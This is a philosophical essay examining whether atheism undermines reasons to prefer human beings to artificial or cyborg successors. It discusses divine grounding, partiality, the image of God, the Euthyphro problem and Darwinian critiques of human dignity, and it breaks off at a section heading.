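# Does rejecting God remove the reason to prefer human beings to artificial or cyborg successors?

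## The argument and its steps

Technology has made it less certain that human beings will be part of the distant future, though people usually picture them there. Engineers may build machines that do nearly everything better than people do, and medicine may alter people so deeply that nobody is sure whether to call them human. Either way, beings very unlike us could come to lead civilisation, doing its science, making its art and deciding its direction. If those beings were happier and wiser than we are, would we have any good reason to mind? *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) opposes giving way to machines, but acknowledges that once AI is better and smarter than we are, resistance might look like parochial selfishness.

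A long religious tradition has an answer. God made human beings and gave them a worth that nothing we build can have, so the preference for humans does not depend on how well humans perform. Call this view divine grounding. A person with a non-theistic worldview, meaning any outlook on which no God exists who gives human beings their worth, cannot use that answer, even if the outlook has plenty of room for other moral truths. Some writers conclude that such a person has no special reason to prefer human beings. A special reason is a reason to favour humans that is not just a reason to favour whoever has the most welfare, intelligence or other valued feature. The reasoning goes like this:

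1. Human nature as such has a special standing only if God gave it one.
2. There is no God.
3. So human nature as such has no special standing.
4. What then counts is features such as welfare, understanding and creativity.
5. Artificial or cyborg beings could have more of these features than humans have.
6. So it would be better if such beings carried civilisation on.

A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. In *Why Should the Human Species Survive?*, the Christian theologian Roger Olson accepts step 1 and denies step 2. He argues that unless a creator has given human beings a special significance, nobody can show that the survival of the species is objectively good, and preferring it is only speciesism. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Critics consider it a prejudice, though some philosophers defend it.

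The writer David Shapiro accepts much of the rest of the argument but rejects step 6. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) reasons that unless people have something like souls, nothing about them is physically special, and that machines will surpass them at almost every capability that matters.

Some expert opinion supports step 5. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of forecasters, asked how likely it is that computer systems could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. Doubters could point to theories on which experience requires a biological body. The result matters most for welfare, since it is hard to see how a machine that felt nothing could be happy. But step 5 requires machines to have more welfare than people, and the result doesn't show that they would.

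### What "human nature" can mean

The phrase human nature "as such" in Step 1 is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* points out that even the word "human" has several meanings, which often go unnoticed. Three senses matter for the argument.

Human nature can mean membership of the biological species *Homo sapiens*, which split from its nearest relatives an estimated 150,000 years ago. A newborn baby and a person in a permanent coma both have human nature in this sense, but a machine that joked and grieved exactly as we do would not.

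It can also mean the typical human way of living and feeling: a long childhood, love for particular people, ageing, the fear of death. Descendants who never age and can switch off grief at will might still belong to the species without living this way. Aristotle treated the fully developed human form as a target that members of the species ought to grow into, as well as a description of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether any idea like this remains plausible for people who reject purposes in nature that rest on theology. That doubt gives Step 1 some of its appeal, because if nobody set the target, it is not obvious why missing it would be a failure.

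Human nature can also mean capacities, above all reason, as in the old description of man as the rational animal. This sense gives little reason to prefer humans to machines, because a machine that reasoned would share the valued capacity. One response is to value whatever machines cannot yet do. *Why Christian Intellectuals Are So Unsettled by AI*, in The Atlantic, uses the critic Leif Weatherby's term for this habit, "remainder humanism". The difficulty is that machines keep gaining abilities, which leaves less that only humans can do. The argument therefore matters most where "human nature" means the species or the typical human life.

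### Artificial and cyborg successors

An artificial successor is a being that was built, has no human ancestors by birth, and takes over the leading role in civilisation. An example would be a population of AI systems that runs the laboratories, courts and shipyards after people have stopped doing so. A cyborg successor descends from humans, but technology has changed it so much that it is unclear whether it is still human. An example would be the great-grandchildren in a family where each generation replaces more of the brain with electronics, until they think in ways their ancestors could not follow.

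People who look forward to a posthuman future divide along this line. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026), who is hostile to both camps, contrasts those who want transformed versions of ourselves with those who would let autonomous machines displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". The boundary is not always sharp. Sauchelli, writing on the meaning of "existential risk", considers whether some AIs could be "some of us", in which case a future containing only them might not count as our extinction.

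Steps 5 and 6 treat the two sorts of successor alike. Somebody who cares about descendants may treat them differently, welcoming the electronic great-grandchildren but regarding the AI systems as strangers.

### From "no special standing" to "only features count"

The argument needs an extra premise between steps 3 and 4, which the notion of moral status helps to identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. A dog has moral status if its pain is in itself a reason not to kick it, whatever the consequences for its owner. A fingernail has no moral status, so people need no justification for cutting theirs.

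Many philosophers think that a being's moral status depends on what it can do or feel. If so, a machine could have as much status as a person. The rival view, that belonging to the human species is enough, faces a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an imaginary case. A species of Martians is as clever as we are, and one Martian and one human have the same severe mental impairment. If only human membership counts, the human has full status and the Martian does not, which seems arbitrary because the two are alike in every capacity. Critics of speciesism make the same objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* describes species membership as luck, no more morally interesting than being born in Malaysia or Canada.

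Even if all of that is right, step 4 does not follow, because moral status gives only impartial reasons. These hold for any agent, whatever that agent is or is attached to, so an intelligent Martian would have them too. People also have partial reasons, which hold for someone because of their own relation to a thing. A father shares with every stranger an impartial reason not to kill his daughter. He also has a partial reason because she is his, though this does not make her worth more than other children.

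The difference shows up in the form of the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets it out with the example of phoning a friend, using a scheme from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Let *p* stand for any person and *A* for any act. The impartial version of the reason to phone comes from this principle:

*If A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.*

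On that principle a call to a stranger would be just as good, provided that it produced as much happiness. The partial version mentions *p* a second time:

*If A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.*

Philosophers usually call such reasons agent-neutral and agent-relative. Now put one's own kind in the place of the friend:

*If A will help p's own kind to carry on, then p has reason to promote A.*

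This principle does not mention *Homo sapiens* or give human beings special standing in the universe. It would give Martians a reason to favour Martians. A person could accept steps 1, 2 and 3 and still act on it.

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, compares the preference for humanity to the preference for one's family: she would not let smarter, kinder and happier people replace her relatives. The comparison is natural, but it needs defending because families share a history and a household, while most members of a species never meet. Nobody proposes loyalty to all mammals or all vertebrates, so a defence would also have to explain why loyalty should extend as far as the species but no further.

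A standard objection to basing moral status on relationships of this kind is that a Martian outside the relationship would have no reason to spare a human infant. This is a serious objection to a theory of moral status, but it is much weaker here because the question is what human beings themselves have reason to want. The argument is therefore missing the premise that every reason to favour humans is impartial. Without that premise, step 4 covers only some of the relevant reasons.

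### From "more of the features" to "better successors"

Step 6 assumes a scale on which successors can rank higher than we do. A scalar view of moral status, on which more understanding brings more status, would supply one. On a threshold view, every being with enough of the relevant capacity has the same full status, so a machine with a thousand times our understanding would be our equal. A problem for the scalar view is that if intelligence raised status without limit, clever people would have a stronger right to life than less clever people, which almost nobody believes.

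A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, can reach step 6 another way. On this view everyone's welfare counts equally, and a civilisation of happier beings contains more of it. The threshold view of status does not rule this out. But the argument assumes that a machine's happiness and a person's are amounts of the same thing, and that welfare alone decides the matter. If understanding and creativity also count, as in step 4, anyone making the argument must also say how much creativity makes up for a given loss of happiness.

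Some writers doubt that a common scale exists. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, a Christian essay, calls the assumption that there is one "commensurability" and illustrates it with a contest held in May 2026. An intern named Aimé Gérard sorted packages against a humanoid robot for ten hours and won, 12,924 packages to 12,732. Anyone who took his victory as a defence of human worth would have to give up that defence when a faster robot arrived. The essay therefore advises against basing human worth on such contests, and a non-believer can accept that advice without accepting the theology.

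*Technological Transcendence* draws a related difficulty about cyborgs from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Courage and loyalty are virtues in a human life. If they were not virtues for a cyborg, a human would have no context in which to choose to become one. It would then be unclear whose standards should decide which life is better.

Agreement on the ranking would not be enough to establish step 6. Shapiro objects that being superior does not imply that one must take over. Nobody has a duty to hand over their piano to a better pianist in the next street. The argument must also show that only the amount of the valued features in the future matters, and not who has them.

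### May, have reason to, and worth more

Discussions of the argument often run together three claims about favouring human beings:

- We *may* favour them: doing so is not wrong.
- We *have reason* to favour them: something counts in favour of doing so.
- They are *objectively worth more*: any impartial judge would have to rank them higher.

A person can be permitted to prefer something without having much reason to prefer it. I may spend an evening on a crossword when I could have raised money for a hospital, even though I have little reason to do the crossword. In a survey of the ethics of partiality, Lange (2022) distinguishes such permissions, which let people do less than the impartial best, from duties to give priority to those close to them. A parent who puts her own child first usually has both the permission and a reason, and she need not think her child is worth more than the child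 next door.

The third claim is about whether things matter absolutely, from an imagined standpoint that belongs to no one in particular. Philosophers sometimes call this the cosmic point of view. The claim also goes beyond human dignity, the worth that every human being is said to have equally and that others must respect, because equal worth among humans doesn't settle how humans compare with anything else.

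Olson's essay shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. Olson mainly argues against the third, saying that without God the survival of our species does not objectively matter. Olson then infers that no reasonable argument can favour promoting that survival, and allows only that people may express a personal or communal perspective. But reasons to favour one's own group come from a communal perspective. If steps 1 to 3 are sound, they defeat the claim that humans are objectively worth more because of their nature. They do not by themselves refute the claims that we may favour humans or have reason to.

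### Replacing a kind and killing its members

The argument is about who should come after us, not whether anyone may kill living people. On most accounts of moral status, living people have full moral status and therefore a very strong claim against being killed, even for the sake of some other valuable creature. They would keep that claim even if every step of the argument were true.

The two questions are easier to tell apart in a case where the last human generation freely decides to have no children. Its members live long, contented lives and teach artificial minds to take over. Nobody dies early, but humanity ends. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, before testing public opinion, describes a view on which extinction is bad mainly because everyone alive would die. Somebody who held that view would find little to regret in this case, but many people do find something to regret. Mogensen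 (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, and that the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, similarly doubts that most people, when pressed, take "humanity" to mean just the humans now living.

Successors might also lead civilisation while humans lived on beside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view and thinks it implausible, arguing that posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources. That is a prediction about how posthumans would use their power, whereas step 6 is only the claim that it would be better for the successors to carry civilisation on. A person could accept that claim and still insist that humans keep a place to live.

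Writers on the subject have taken up different steps:

- The doctrine of the image of God bears on step 1, and Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, traces a shift away from locating that image in what humans are and towards their God-given role and relationships.
- James Rachels and John Gray, neither of them a believer, bear on step 3, since both ask what remains of human uniqueness once its religious support has gone.
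- Derek Shiller argues through steps 4 to 6 that humanity should make way for artificial beings with better lives.
- Successionists, who think that artificial minds should take humanity's place or that it would be good if they did, assert step 6, against which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) objects that value is always value to someone.
- Bernard Williams resists the move from step 3 to step 4 by defending loyalty to one's own species without any backing from the universe.
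- Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas dispute step 1 by seeking limits in human nature that do not depend on God, while Nick Bostrom defends the dignity of posthumans.
- Samuel Scheffler, John Danaher and G. A. Cohen bear on step 6, because their work helps to show whether artificial heirs could give us what we want from future generations.
- Joe Carlsmith and Robin Hanson bear on the route from step 2 to step 6, where the issue is whether a universe without God gives us any reason to trust the beings that come after us.

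## The image of God: what belief would supply

According to Step 1, human nature has a special standing only if God gave it one. Many believers agree and add that God did, usually citing the verse in Genesis where God makes human beings in the divine image. This raises two questions. Would human worth vanish without God? And would belief in God give anyone a reason to prefer humans to their successors?

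### Survival as a bare assertion

In *Why Should the Human Species Survive?*, Roger Olson starts from a claim he often hears from atheists, that people should live for the common good so that the species may survive. He asks why it should survive, since species die out all the time and ours has damaged the earth more than any other. He thinks conscience can't supply a reason if it is only an evolutionary adaptation. He concludes that, without God, the case for human survival is "a mere assertion without reason to support it".

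Olson accepts that atheists can be good people, but argues that their outlook gives them no objective reason to be good. He compares doctors and nurses in Germany in the late 1930s, who willingly killed people they judged to have no quality of life, with residents of a French village who risked their lives during the war to shelter Jews. He thinks the villagers' conduct can be objectively better only if there is a law higher than any human law.

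These examples concern the killing of living people, not who should come after them, and secular accounts of moral status also condemn such killing. Olson would ask what those accounts are based on, since he thinks that without God there is no objective morality, only what people and societies make up for themselves.

But if nothing is objectively good without God, then happiness and intelligence aren't either, so it cannot be objectively better for happier, cleverer machines to carry on civilisation. Steps 4 to 6 of the argument about successors would then fail, along with the claim that humans have objective worth. A non-believer whom Olson persuaded would have no more objective reason to hand over to the machines than to keep them out. She would still have her personal and communal attachments, which for most people are to other human beings.

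To reach step 6, the argument needs the narrower claim that welfare matters with or without God but human nature matters only with God. Olson gives no reason to treat the two differently. Someone who thinks pain is bad in itself, whether or not God exists, has already accepted one value that doesn't depend on God, and would have to explain why there could not be others.

### Whether dignity needs a source

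In *God, Naturalism, and the Foundations of Morality*, the Christian philosopher Paul Copan grants that non-believers know many moral truths. An atheist can see as clearly as anyone that torturing babies for fun is wrong. Copan's explanation is that atheists, too, bear the image of God. But he argues that knowing people have dignity doesn't explain how they came to have it.

Copan's main argument is that naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world, cannot explain human dignity. If naturalism is true, human beings came from physical processes that had no value or purpose. Copan thinks such processes could not produce dignity, however complicated they became: "from valuelessness, valuelessness comes." If people come from a supremely valuable God, their dignity comes from something that already has value.

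The philosopher David Brink, an atheist, suggests that worth might depend on physical things in much the way consciousness does. No single brain cell is conscious, but many philosophers think that consciousness depends entirely on brain cells. Copan answers that nobody can explain how matter gives rise to consciousness either. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have the explanation, but it doesn't show that worth cannot arise from matter, just as our ignorance about consciousness doesn't show that brains don't produce it.

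Copan also objects to treating moral truths as brute facts, meaning facts with no explanation. If it was always true that persons deserve respect, he considers it a staggering coincidence that evolution happened to produce persons after billions of years. The coincidence seems less staggering if the moral truth is conditional, so that if persons exist, they deserve respect. That could be true even in a universe where persons never appeared, just as truths about triangles hold whether or not anyone draws one.

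His worry about evolution is harder to answer. He borrows an example from Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson, who imagine that we had evolved with the needs of termites. We would then have admired eating the dead and found burial disgusting. If our moral beliefs depend so much on our ancestry, it is unclear why we should trust them. The same doubt applies to the belief that more happiness is better, so it doesn't help the case for replacing humans with happier machines.

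Even if Copan is right on every point, he has not established step 1. That step says *only if*, and Copan mostly argues that dignity is much *likelier* if God exists. Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's odds, makes the difference clear. Let *G* be the claim that God exists and *D* the claim that humans have dignity:

*odds of G given D = odds of G × (probability of D if G ÷ probability of D if not G)*

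Suppose a woman starts with odds of 1 to 100 that God exists, and agrees with Copan that human dignity is ten times more likely if God exists than if God does not. If she is sure that humans have dignity, her odds on God should rise to 1 to 10. She would still think there is probably no God while being sure that humans have dignity. Step 1 would require the probability of dignity without God to be zero.

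Copan himself argues that if objective moral values exist, we have good reason to believe in God. A reader who is more confident of human dignity than of atheism could take his argument as a reason to doubt step 2 rather than to accept step 3.

It is also unclear whether Copan's argument favours humans in particular. He wants to explain how valuable beings who are self-aware, reason and bear moral responsibility came to exist. A machine with those traits would need explaining in the same way. The principle that value comes from value would not exclude such a machine, because its makers would be valuable beings. Copan allows that God could have started an evolutionary process that led to us. A believer who accepts that would need a further reason to deny that God could work through engineers.

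### A capacity, an office or a relationship

To single out human beings, a believer needs the more specific claim that they alone on earth bear God's image. The Bible uses the phrase only a few times and never defines it. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who writes about AI, sorts the interpretations into three groups. The image may be something humans have, such as reason, something they do, above all exercising dominion over the earth, or it may lie in the relationships they establish and maintain. Herzfeld notes that attempts to build artificial intelligence have followed similar lines.

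For much of Christian history, theologians usually understood the image of God as a capacity, such as reason. Augustine located it in the rational soul, with its powers of memory, understanding and will. On this reading, an artificial being that could really reason would have at least part of the image. Some philosophers deny that any computer could reason. John Searle argued that a computer simulating thought does not think, just as a computer simulating digestion does not digest. But even if Searle were right, reason would not be unique to humans. In the Theopolis Institute essay, Jonathan Barlow points out that Christians already believe that angels reason, speak and learn from experience.

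A believer could say that what matters is having a soul, which only God can give. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that God gives one to each embryo able to receive it. Whether a machine could have a soul would then depend on God's choice. Alan Turing made this point in 1950, when he suggested that people who built thinking machines would not be usurping God's power to create souls, just as parents do not usurp it by having children.

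If the image of God is an office, ability matters less. God tells the first humans to rule over the fish, the birds and the livestock, and many scholars compare their position to a vassal's governing for an emperor. Barlow quotes a description of the image as "primarily a job description". An artificial successor that ran the courts and farms would do much of the job, perhaps better than humans do. But it would not hold the office, just as a clerk does not hold a judge's office by knowing more law than the judge.

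This reading also gives believers a reason to prefer human beings that doesn't depend on their being worth more than machines. If God has given human beings a post, they are not free to abandon it. But God could appoint a new representative, and humans can delegate so much that they hold the post only in name. Barlow thinks believers may need AI's help to fulfil their task, and he calls AI an image of man, made to serve human purposes as humans serve God's. But he also warns that people tend to hand over their judgement and conscience to what they have made.

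Evolutionary and cognitive science prompted the shift towards offices and relationships that Dorobantu traces, by making it harder to maintain that humans are distinctive. The philosopher James Rachels went further and argued that Darwin had removed the doctrine's support. On the relational reading, the image lies in people's personal relationships with God and with one another. Many people already confide in chatbots, though it is uncertain whether anything on the machine's side counts as a relationship. Nobody could test whether a machine had a relationship with God, but it would seem to qualify if God loved it and it could respond.

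So an artificial being could, in principle, have the image on any of these readings, at least if God wished it. But Christians also believe that God became a human being, a point Barlow emphasises. Jesus was not an angel, though angels have many of the abilities that humans have, and he is not an AI. No improvement in machines could change that. The incarnation singles out humanity, roughly in the sense of the biological species, since it concerns flesh and blood. Jews, Muslims and others who believe in God but not in the incarnation cannot appeal to it. Christians can, but they still have to explain why the kind of being that God became should also be the kind that leads civilisation.

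Some theologians combine the readings. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, offers a holistic account in which the image includes people's history with God, their conduct towards others, and something within the whole person, body and mind, that moves them to live out that history. The Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck wrote that a human being *is* the image of God rather than *having* it. On this kind of view, a machine that equalled us in reasoning would not be an image of God for that reason alone, because reasoning is only one part of what we are. Cyborg successors are a harder case. If the whole embodied person is the image, replacing enough of the body would remove it, but the doctrine does not specify how much.

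Pope Leo XIV has written an encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of industrial workers. Barlow considers the new encyclical's approach to the image of God holistic, like Bavinck's.

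*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, bases a person's worth on being made in God's image, not on skills or achievements. Like Barlow's advice about contests with robots, this view lets people keep their worth even if machines achieve more than they do, but it leaves open whether God could give the same worth to something else.

### Believers who would change human nature

A believer who grounds human worth in God is not committed to keeping human nature as it is. In a speech that the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote in 1486, God tells Adam that he is neither mortal nor immortal and may fashion himself into whatever shape he prefers. He can sink to the level of the brutes or be reborn into "the higher forms, which are divine". In this account, God gives human beings a special standing by leaving them unfinished. Someone who takes the speech seriously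 could think God gave us freedom so that we could change human nature. But Pico's Adam rises by his soul's judgement, and it is a stretch to apply that to brain implants.

The Yale theologian Miroslav Volf discusses the speech in Christianity Today's *The Transhumanist Question* and calls Pico the unofficial saint of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Volf doesn't share their aim, because he thinks there is beauty and goodness in being merely human, as there is in being an eagle or a dolphin, and that God sanctified human finitude and fragility by taking on human flesh. Only the second reason requires Christian belief. An atheist can also find something good in being an eagle, and would probably regret it if someone turned all eagles into faster, cleverer birds.

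Volf nevertheless has no objection in principle to upgrades, including tools built into the body. When a secular colleague in a course they taught together at Yale held up a blood-pressure pill and told the students that modern medicine works better than God, Volf replied that they both denied a god who is incompatible with human inventiveness. The God he believes in works through it. His test for a new technology is whether it helps people to follow Christ's example of humility and service. Because that test concerns character far more than anatomy, it would count against someone who used an improved body to dominate others but might give little reason to object to a cyborg who nursed the sick.

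Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, goes much further and thinks of God as posthuman. In *Will posthumans all doubt their own existence?* (2010), he writes, "If there is no God, you almost certainly will not become one." He calls his reasoning the New God Argument. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose that civilisations like ours usually learn to create worlds, and that each creates a thousand worlds like its own. Created worlds would then outnumber the others by a thousand to one, so we should expect to live in a created one. If nobody created our world, that suggests that civilisations rarely learn to create worlds, and we probably won't either.

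The inference assumes that advanced beings would want to create worlds like this one, with its wars and diseases, and that we should treat our world as a random pick from all the worlds there are. Even if the argument fails, it bears on step 1, because on Cannon's view a posthuman future is something for a believer to hope for, and God is the evidence that it can happen. Cannon admits that, by the standards of traditional supernatural theism, some might call him an atheist. A posthuman God also seems an unlikely source of *all* worth, since one could ask where that God's own worth came from.

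A less developed version of this hope appeared in June 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel identifies as a Christian, and according to Fortune (2026) he has since lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco and Rome. Heer (2025) reproduces part of the interview in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*. Douthat said many people in AI seemed to want a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, and suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated and said he didn't know. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel said the question implied many others. Asked directly whether the human race should survive, he said yes, but added that he would like us "to radically solve these problems". He then talked about using technology to defeat death and achieve the eternal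 life that Christianity promises.

Heer concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. That is a lot to infer from a pause, especially since Thiel answered yes. "The human race" could mean people as they are now or people altered so that they never die, and someone who hopes for such alteration has a reason to hesitate. Christians have long hoped for transformed bodies after the resurrection, but believing that God gave humans their worth does not settle whether Christians may try to build such bodies themselves.

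### The Euthyphro problem

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods approve of what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they approve of it. A similar question about human worth is whether God values human beings because of what they are like, or whether they are valuable because God values them.

If God values humans because they can reason, love and create, then those features give humans their worth, and would presumably do so even if God did not exist. Artificial beings with the same features would have the same worth. A believer who says this reaches step 4, where only features count, without denying God's existence.

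Suppose instead that humans are valuable only because God decreed it. God could then have chosen dolphins, and could still extend the decree to machines. Nothing about human beings would explain why God chose them. Believers would also need to know the exact terms of the decree, for instance whether it covered a great-grandchild whose brain was mostly electronic.

Copan thinks that goodness is God's own nature, so God neither consults an outside standard nor invents one at will. On this view, a loving and just God could not have commanded cruelty, and human beings have worth because God made them to resemble his nature in certain ways.

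A critic can ask the same question about God's character. Is it good because it is God's, or because it meets some standard? Copan replies that anyone who appeals to an independent standard will face the same question about that standard. Explanations must stop somewhere, and he thinks stopping at God's nature is no more arbitrary than stopping at a moral law. He adds that an evil God would be a contradiction, because "God" means a being who is perfectly good and worthy of worship.

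These are reasonable replies to a critic who thinks that only believers must stop explaining somewhere, but they also help non-believers. If explanations may stop at God's nature, why not at the claim that persons matter, or that a human life is a good thing? Copan answers that an independent standard would not explain how valueless matter produced valuable beings. This repeats his earlier argument, which shows at most that dignity without God is unlikely.

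His reply also works better as an account of what makes anything good than of what makes humans special. Any two things resemble each other in some respect, so an appeal to resemblance makes worth depend on particular features again. If humans have worth because they share a little of God's wisdom and love, a wiser and more loving machine would resemble God more. A believer could then reach step 6. Copan could avoid this by treating resemblance to God as a threshold, but then humans would not rank above such machines either.

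A believer could also compare God's love to that of adoptive parents, who don't pick the child with the best features and wouldn't later exchange her for a cleverer one. Their love isn't arbitrary, because it has a history. If God loves humanity in this way, human worth doesn't depend on having the right features or on a decree that might have chosen dolphins instead. If everyone ought to respect what God loves, this love could also give Martians a reason to respect us, which human affection for humanity could not.

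This is more promising than the appeal to resemblance, but it is awkward for step 1 because it bases God's reason for favouring humanity on partiality. If God can have such a reason, human beings presumably can too, and they have a long history with one another whether or not God exists.

### Religious commitment and opposition to enhancement

Religious Americans object more often than others to altering human beings. In 2016 the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,726 American adults about gene editing to protect babies from disease, brain chips to improve thinking, and synthetic blood to increase strength and stamina. Among people with high religious commitment, at least 60% thought that each of these would meddle with nature and cross a line. In 2018 Pew asked 2,537 adults about changing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease later in life. Among the most religious, 46% considered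 it appropriate, compared with 73% of the least religious. A 2021 Pew survey of 10,260 adults again found that people who were more religious were warier of enhancement.

The gap is large, but nearly half of the most religious people in the 2018 survey accepted the gene editing, and about a quarter of the least religious did not. Religious Americans also differ from other Americans in age and politics, which could explain some of the gap. Pew also did not ask about successors, and a mother who would gladly have her baby's genes edited to prevent heart disease might be horrified at the idea of machines replacing human beings.

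Better surveys could fix these problems and show that losing faith makes people less attached to human nature. That would not settle the moral question, because people who feel less attached to human nature may still have a reason to prefer human beings to artificial or cyborg successors.

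## Rachels and Gray: whether human uniqueness falls with God

In Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, written in the 1880s, the hermit Zarathustra comes down from his mountain and meets an old man who lives in the forest praising God. Zarathustra is amazed that the old man hasn't heard that God is dead. He then tells a crowd in the nearest town that man is something to be overcome, and that human beings will seem to the *Übermensch*, or overman, as apes seem to us.

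The speech resembles a short version of the argument for successors, except that Nietzsche was not asking for happier ones. Zarathustra also warns of the "last man", who is healthy and comfortable, avoids all strain and boasts of having invented happiness. Zarathustra is dismayed when the crowd shouts that it would like to be the last man. He might see a civilisation of perfectly contented machines as another version of the last man.

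Zarathustra proclaims that man must be overcome but offers little argument for it. Two later non-believers, the American philosopher James Rachels and the British philosopher John Gray, argue for step 3, the claim that human nature as such has no special standing.

### What Darwin took away

In *Created from Animals* (1990), Rachels attacked what he called the traditional doctrine of human dignity, which holds that human life has a special value, that non-human life has relatively little, and that morality exists mainly to protect human beings. Dixon (2007) explains in *Darwinism and Human Dignity* that Rachels thought this doctrine rested on two ideas, that God made humans in his image and that only humans are rational.

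Rachels thought that Darwin's discoveries could undermine people's reasons for believing in human dignity, but could not disprove it, because no biological fact entails a conclusion about what has value. Suppose that villagers protect an old well because they believe a saint dug it, and then find a receipt showing that the water company dug it in 1910. The well may still be worth protecting, but the villagers will need another reason to protect it.

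Rachels accepted that God and evolution could both be real. But he thought the image-of-God thesis requires a God who actively designed human beings and made the world as their home, not one who merely set the universe going. Before Darwin, the intricate fit between an eye and its task looked like evidence of such a designer. Natural selection explains the fit without one. Organisms vary at random, those with helpful variations leave more offspring, and these variations build up over many generations. Rachels concluded that we no longer have good reason to think that God designed us or that we bear God's image.

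The philosopher John Lemos objects that Rachels does not adequately consider all the options open to a theist. A theist could hold that God chose the laws of nature because they would eventually produce creatures able to reason and love, without directing each step. A theist could also hold that God left bodies to evolution and supplied souls directly. And if the image of God is an office or a relationship, it may not matter how our bodies came about.

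These options show that someone can consistently believe in both evolution and the image of God, as Rachels had already granted. But none of the options makes the eye evidence of a designer again, so a believer who takes one needs other grounds, such as scripture or religious experience. Many believers always relied on those grounds, and Rachels's argument gives them little reason to change their minds. It has more force against people who inferred God's special care for humanity from how well made we seem to be.

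### Reason in worms and monkeys

The idea that only humans are rational matters more to a person who already rejects God. Aristotle held it without relying on the Bible, and an admirer of Immanuel Kant need not believe in God to keep his view that only beings who can will the moral law have dignity.

Rachels replied that reason evolved like everything else about us, so we should expect to find some of it in other animals. Darwin thought he had found it even in earthworms. He kept worms in pots and noticed that they pulled leaves into their burrows by the pointed tip, which is efficient. To test whether this was blind instinct, he gave them leaves from foreign plants and paper cut into different shapes. The worms still pulled these in efficiently, and not by random trial and error. Darwin also described monkeys whose keepers gave them lumps of sugar wrapped in paper, but sometimes wrapped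 a wasp instead. After a single sting, the monkeys held each packet to their ears and listened for movement before opening it.

This is good evidence that animals can work out how to get what they want, but by "reason" Kant meant the ability to ask whether one *ought* to do something. A worm can find the narrow end of a paper triangle without considering whether it ought to take the paper. Rachels could answer that this ability must also have evolved from simpler ones, so the difference between humans and other animals is still one of degree.

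But differences of degree can have large effects. The difference in speed between an aeroplane taxiing to the runway and one at take-off is a difference of degree, but only the second is about to fly. Ben Dixon uses a similar idea to reconstruct a distinct human dignity from Darwin's writings.

### A dignity built on conscience

Dixon's main tool is a principle about how new abilities arise. In slightly simplified form:

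*If ability X is possible only when capacity C reaches degree D and combines with capacity C′, then having X rather than lacking it is a difference in kind.*

The model for this is Darwin's account of conscience, in which C is intelligence and C′ is the social instincts, the natural tendency to act for the good of others. Dixon gives the example of a hungry man with no money who steals food because his hunger is stronger than his reluctance to harm his community. Once he has eaten, his hunger is gone but his concern for others remains, so he looks back and wishes he had acted differently. An animal with the same instincts but too little intelligence to make that comparison would feel no regret.

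Dixon rests human dignity on more than conscience, because Darwin thought that dogs had "something very like a conscience", and some primates might come closer still. So he applies the principle a second time. Conscience combined with a high degree of reason lets people create institutions such as courts and schools for moral reasons. These institutions help people like Steve to resist temptation and restrain people who feel no remorse. As far as we know, no other animal does anything like this, and Dixon argues that doing it gives humans a special moral status.

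He adds the condition that humans keep this status partly by making their institutions respect whatever has moral value, including the interests of animals. Humans have a poor record of doing this. Gray (2002), in *Straw Dogs*, cites an estimate that North America lost over 70% of its large mammals, and South America 80%, after people arrived, and blames hunting for most of the losses. Dixon begins his paper with a passage from the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who wrote that the Cro-Magnon who killed the last mammoth thought only of steaks, whereas we mourn the passenger pigeon. That mourning is a sign of conscience, but it came too late to save the species.

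Dixon's account also leaves some people out. A man with no conscience lacks the ability that is supposed to give humans their dignity, and so does a newborn baby. Dixon admits this in a note and suggests that, for practical purposes, policy should reflect the fact that most humans have the ability. That may be sensible policy, but it falls short of the traditional idea that all human beings have equal dignity.

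Dixon was comparing humans with other animals, and his account looks different when we compare humans with machines. Darwin thought that *any* animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. If that is right, it is hard to see why a machine with a powerful intellect and something like social instincts could not acquire one too. Such a machine might behave better than we do, for example by running fairer courts or treating pigs more kindly.

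But intelligence without the social instincts would not be enough. A machine that beat us in every exam but cared about nobody would never feel Steve's regret, however clever it became, so Dixon's account gives people a reason to prefer humans to successors of that sort. That reason favours anyone who has a conscience and acts on it, so it isn't specific to humans.

### Moral individualism

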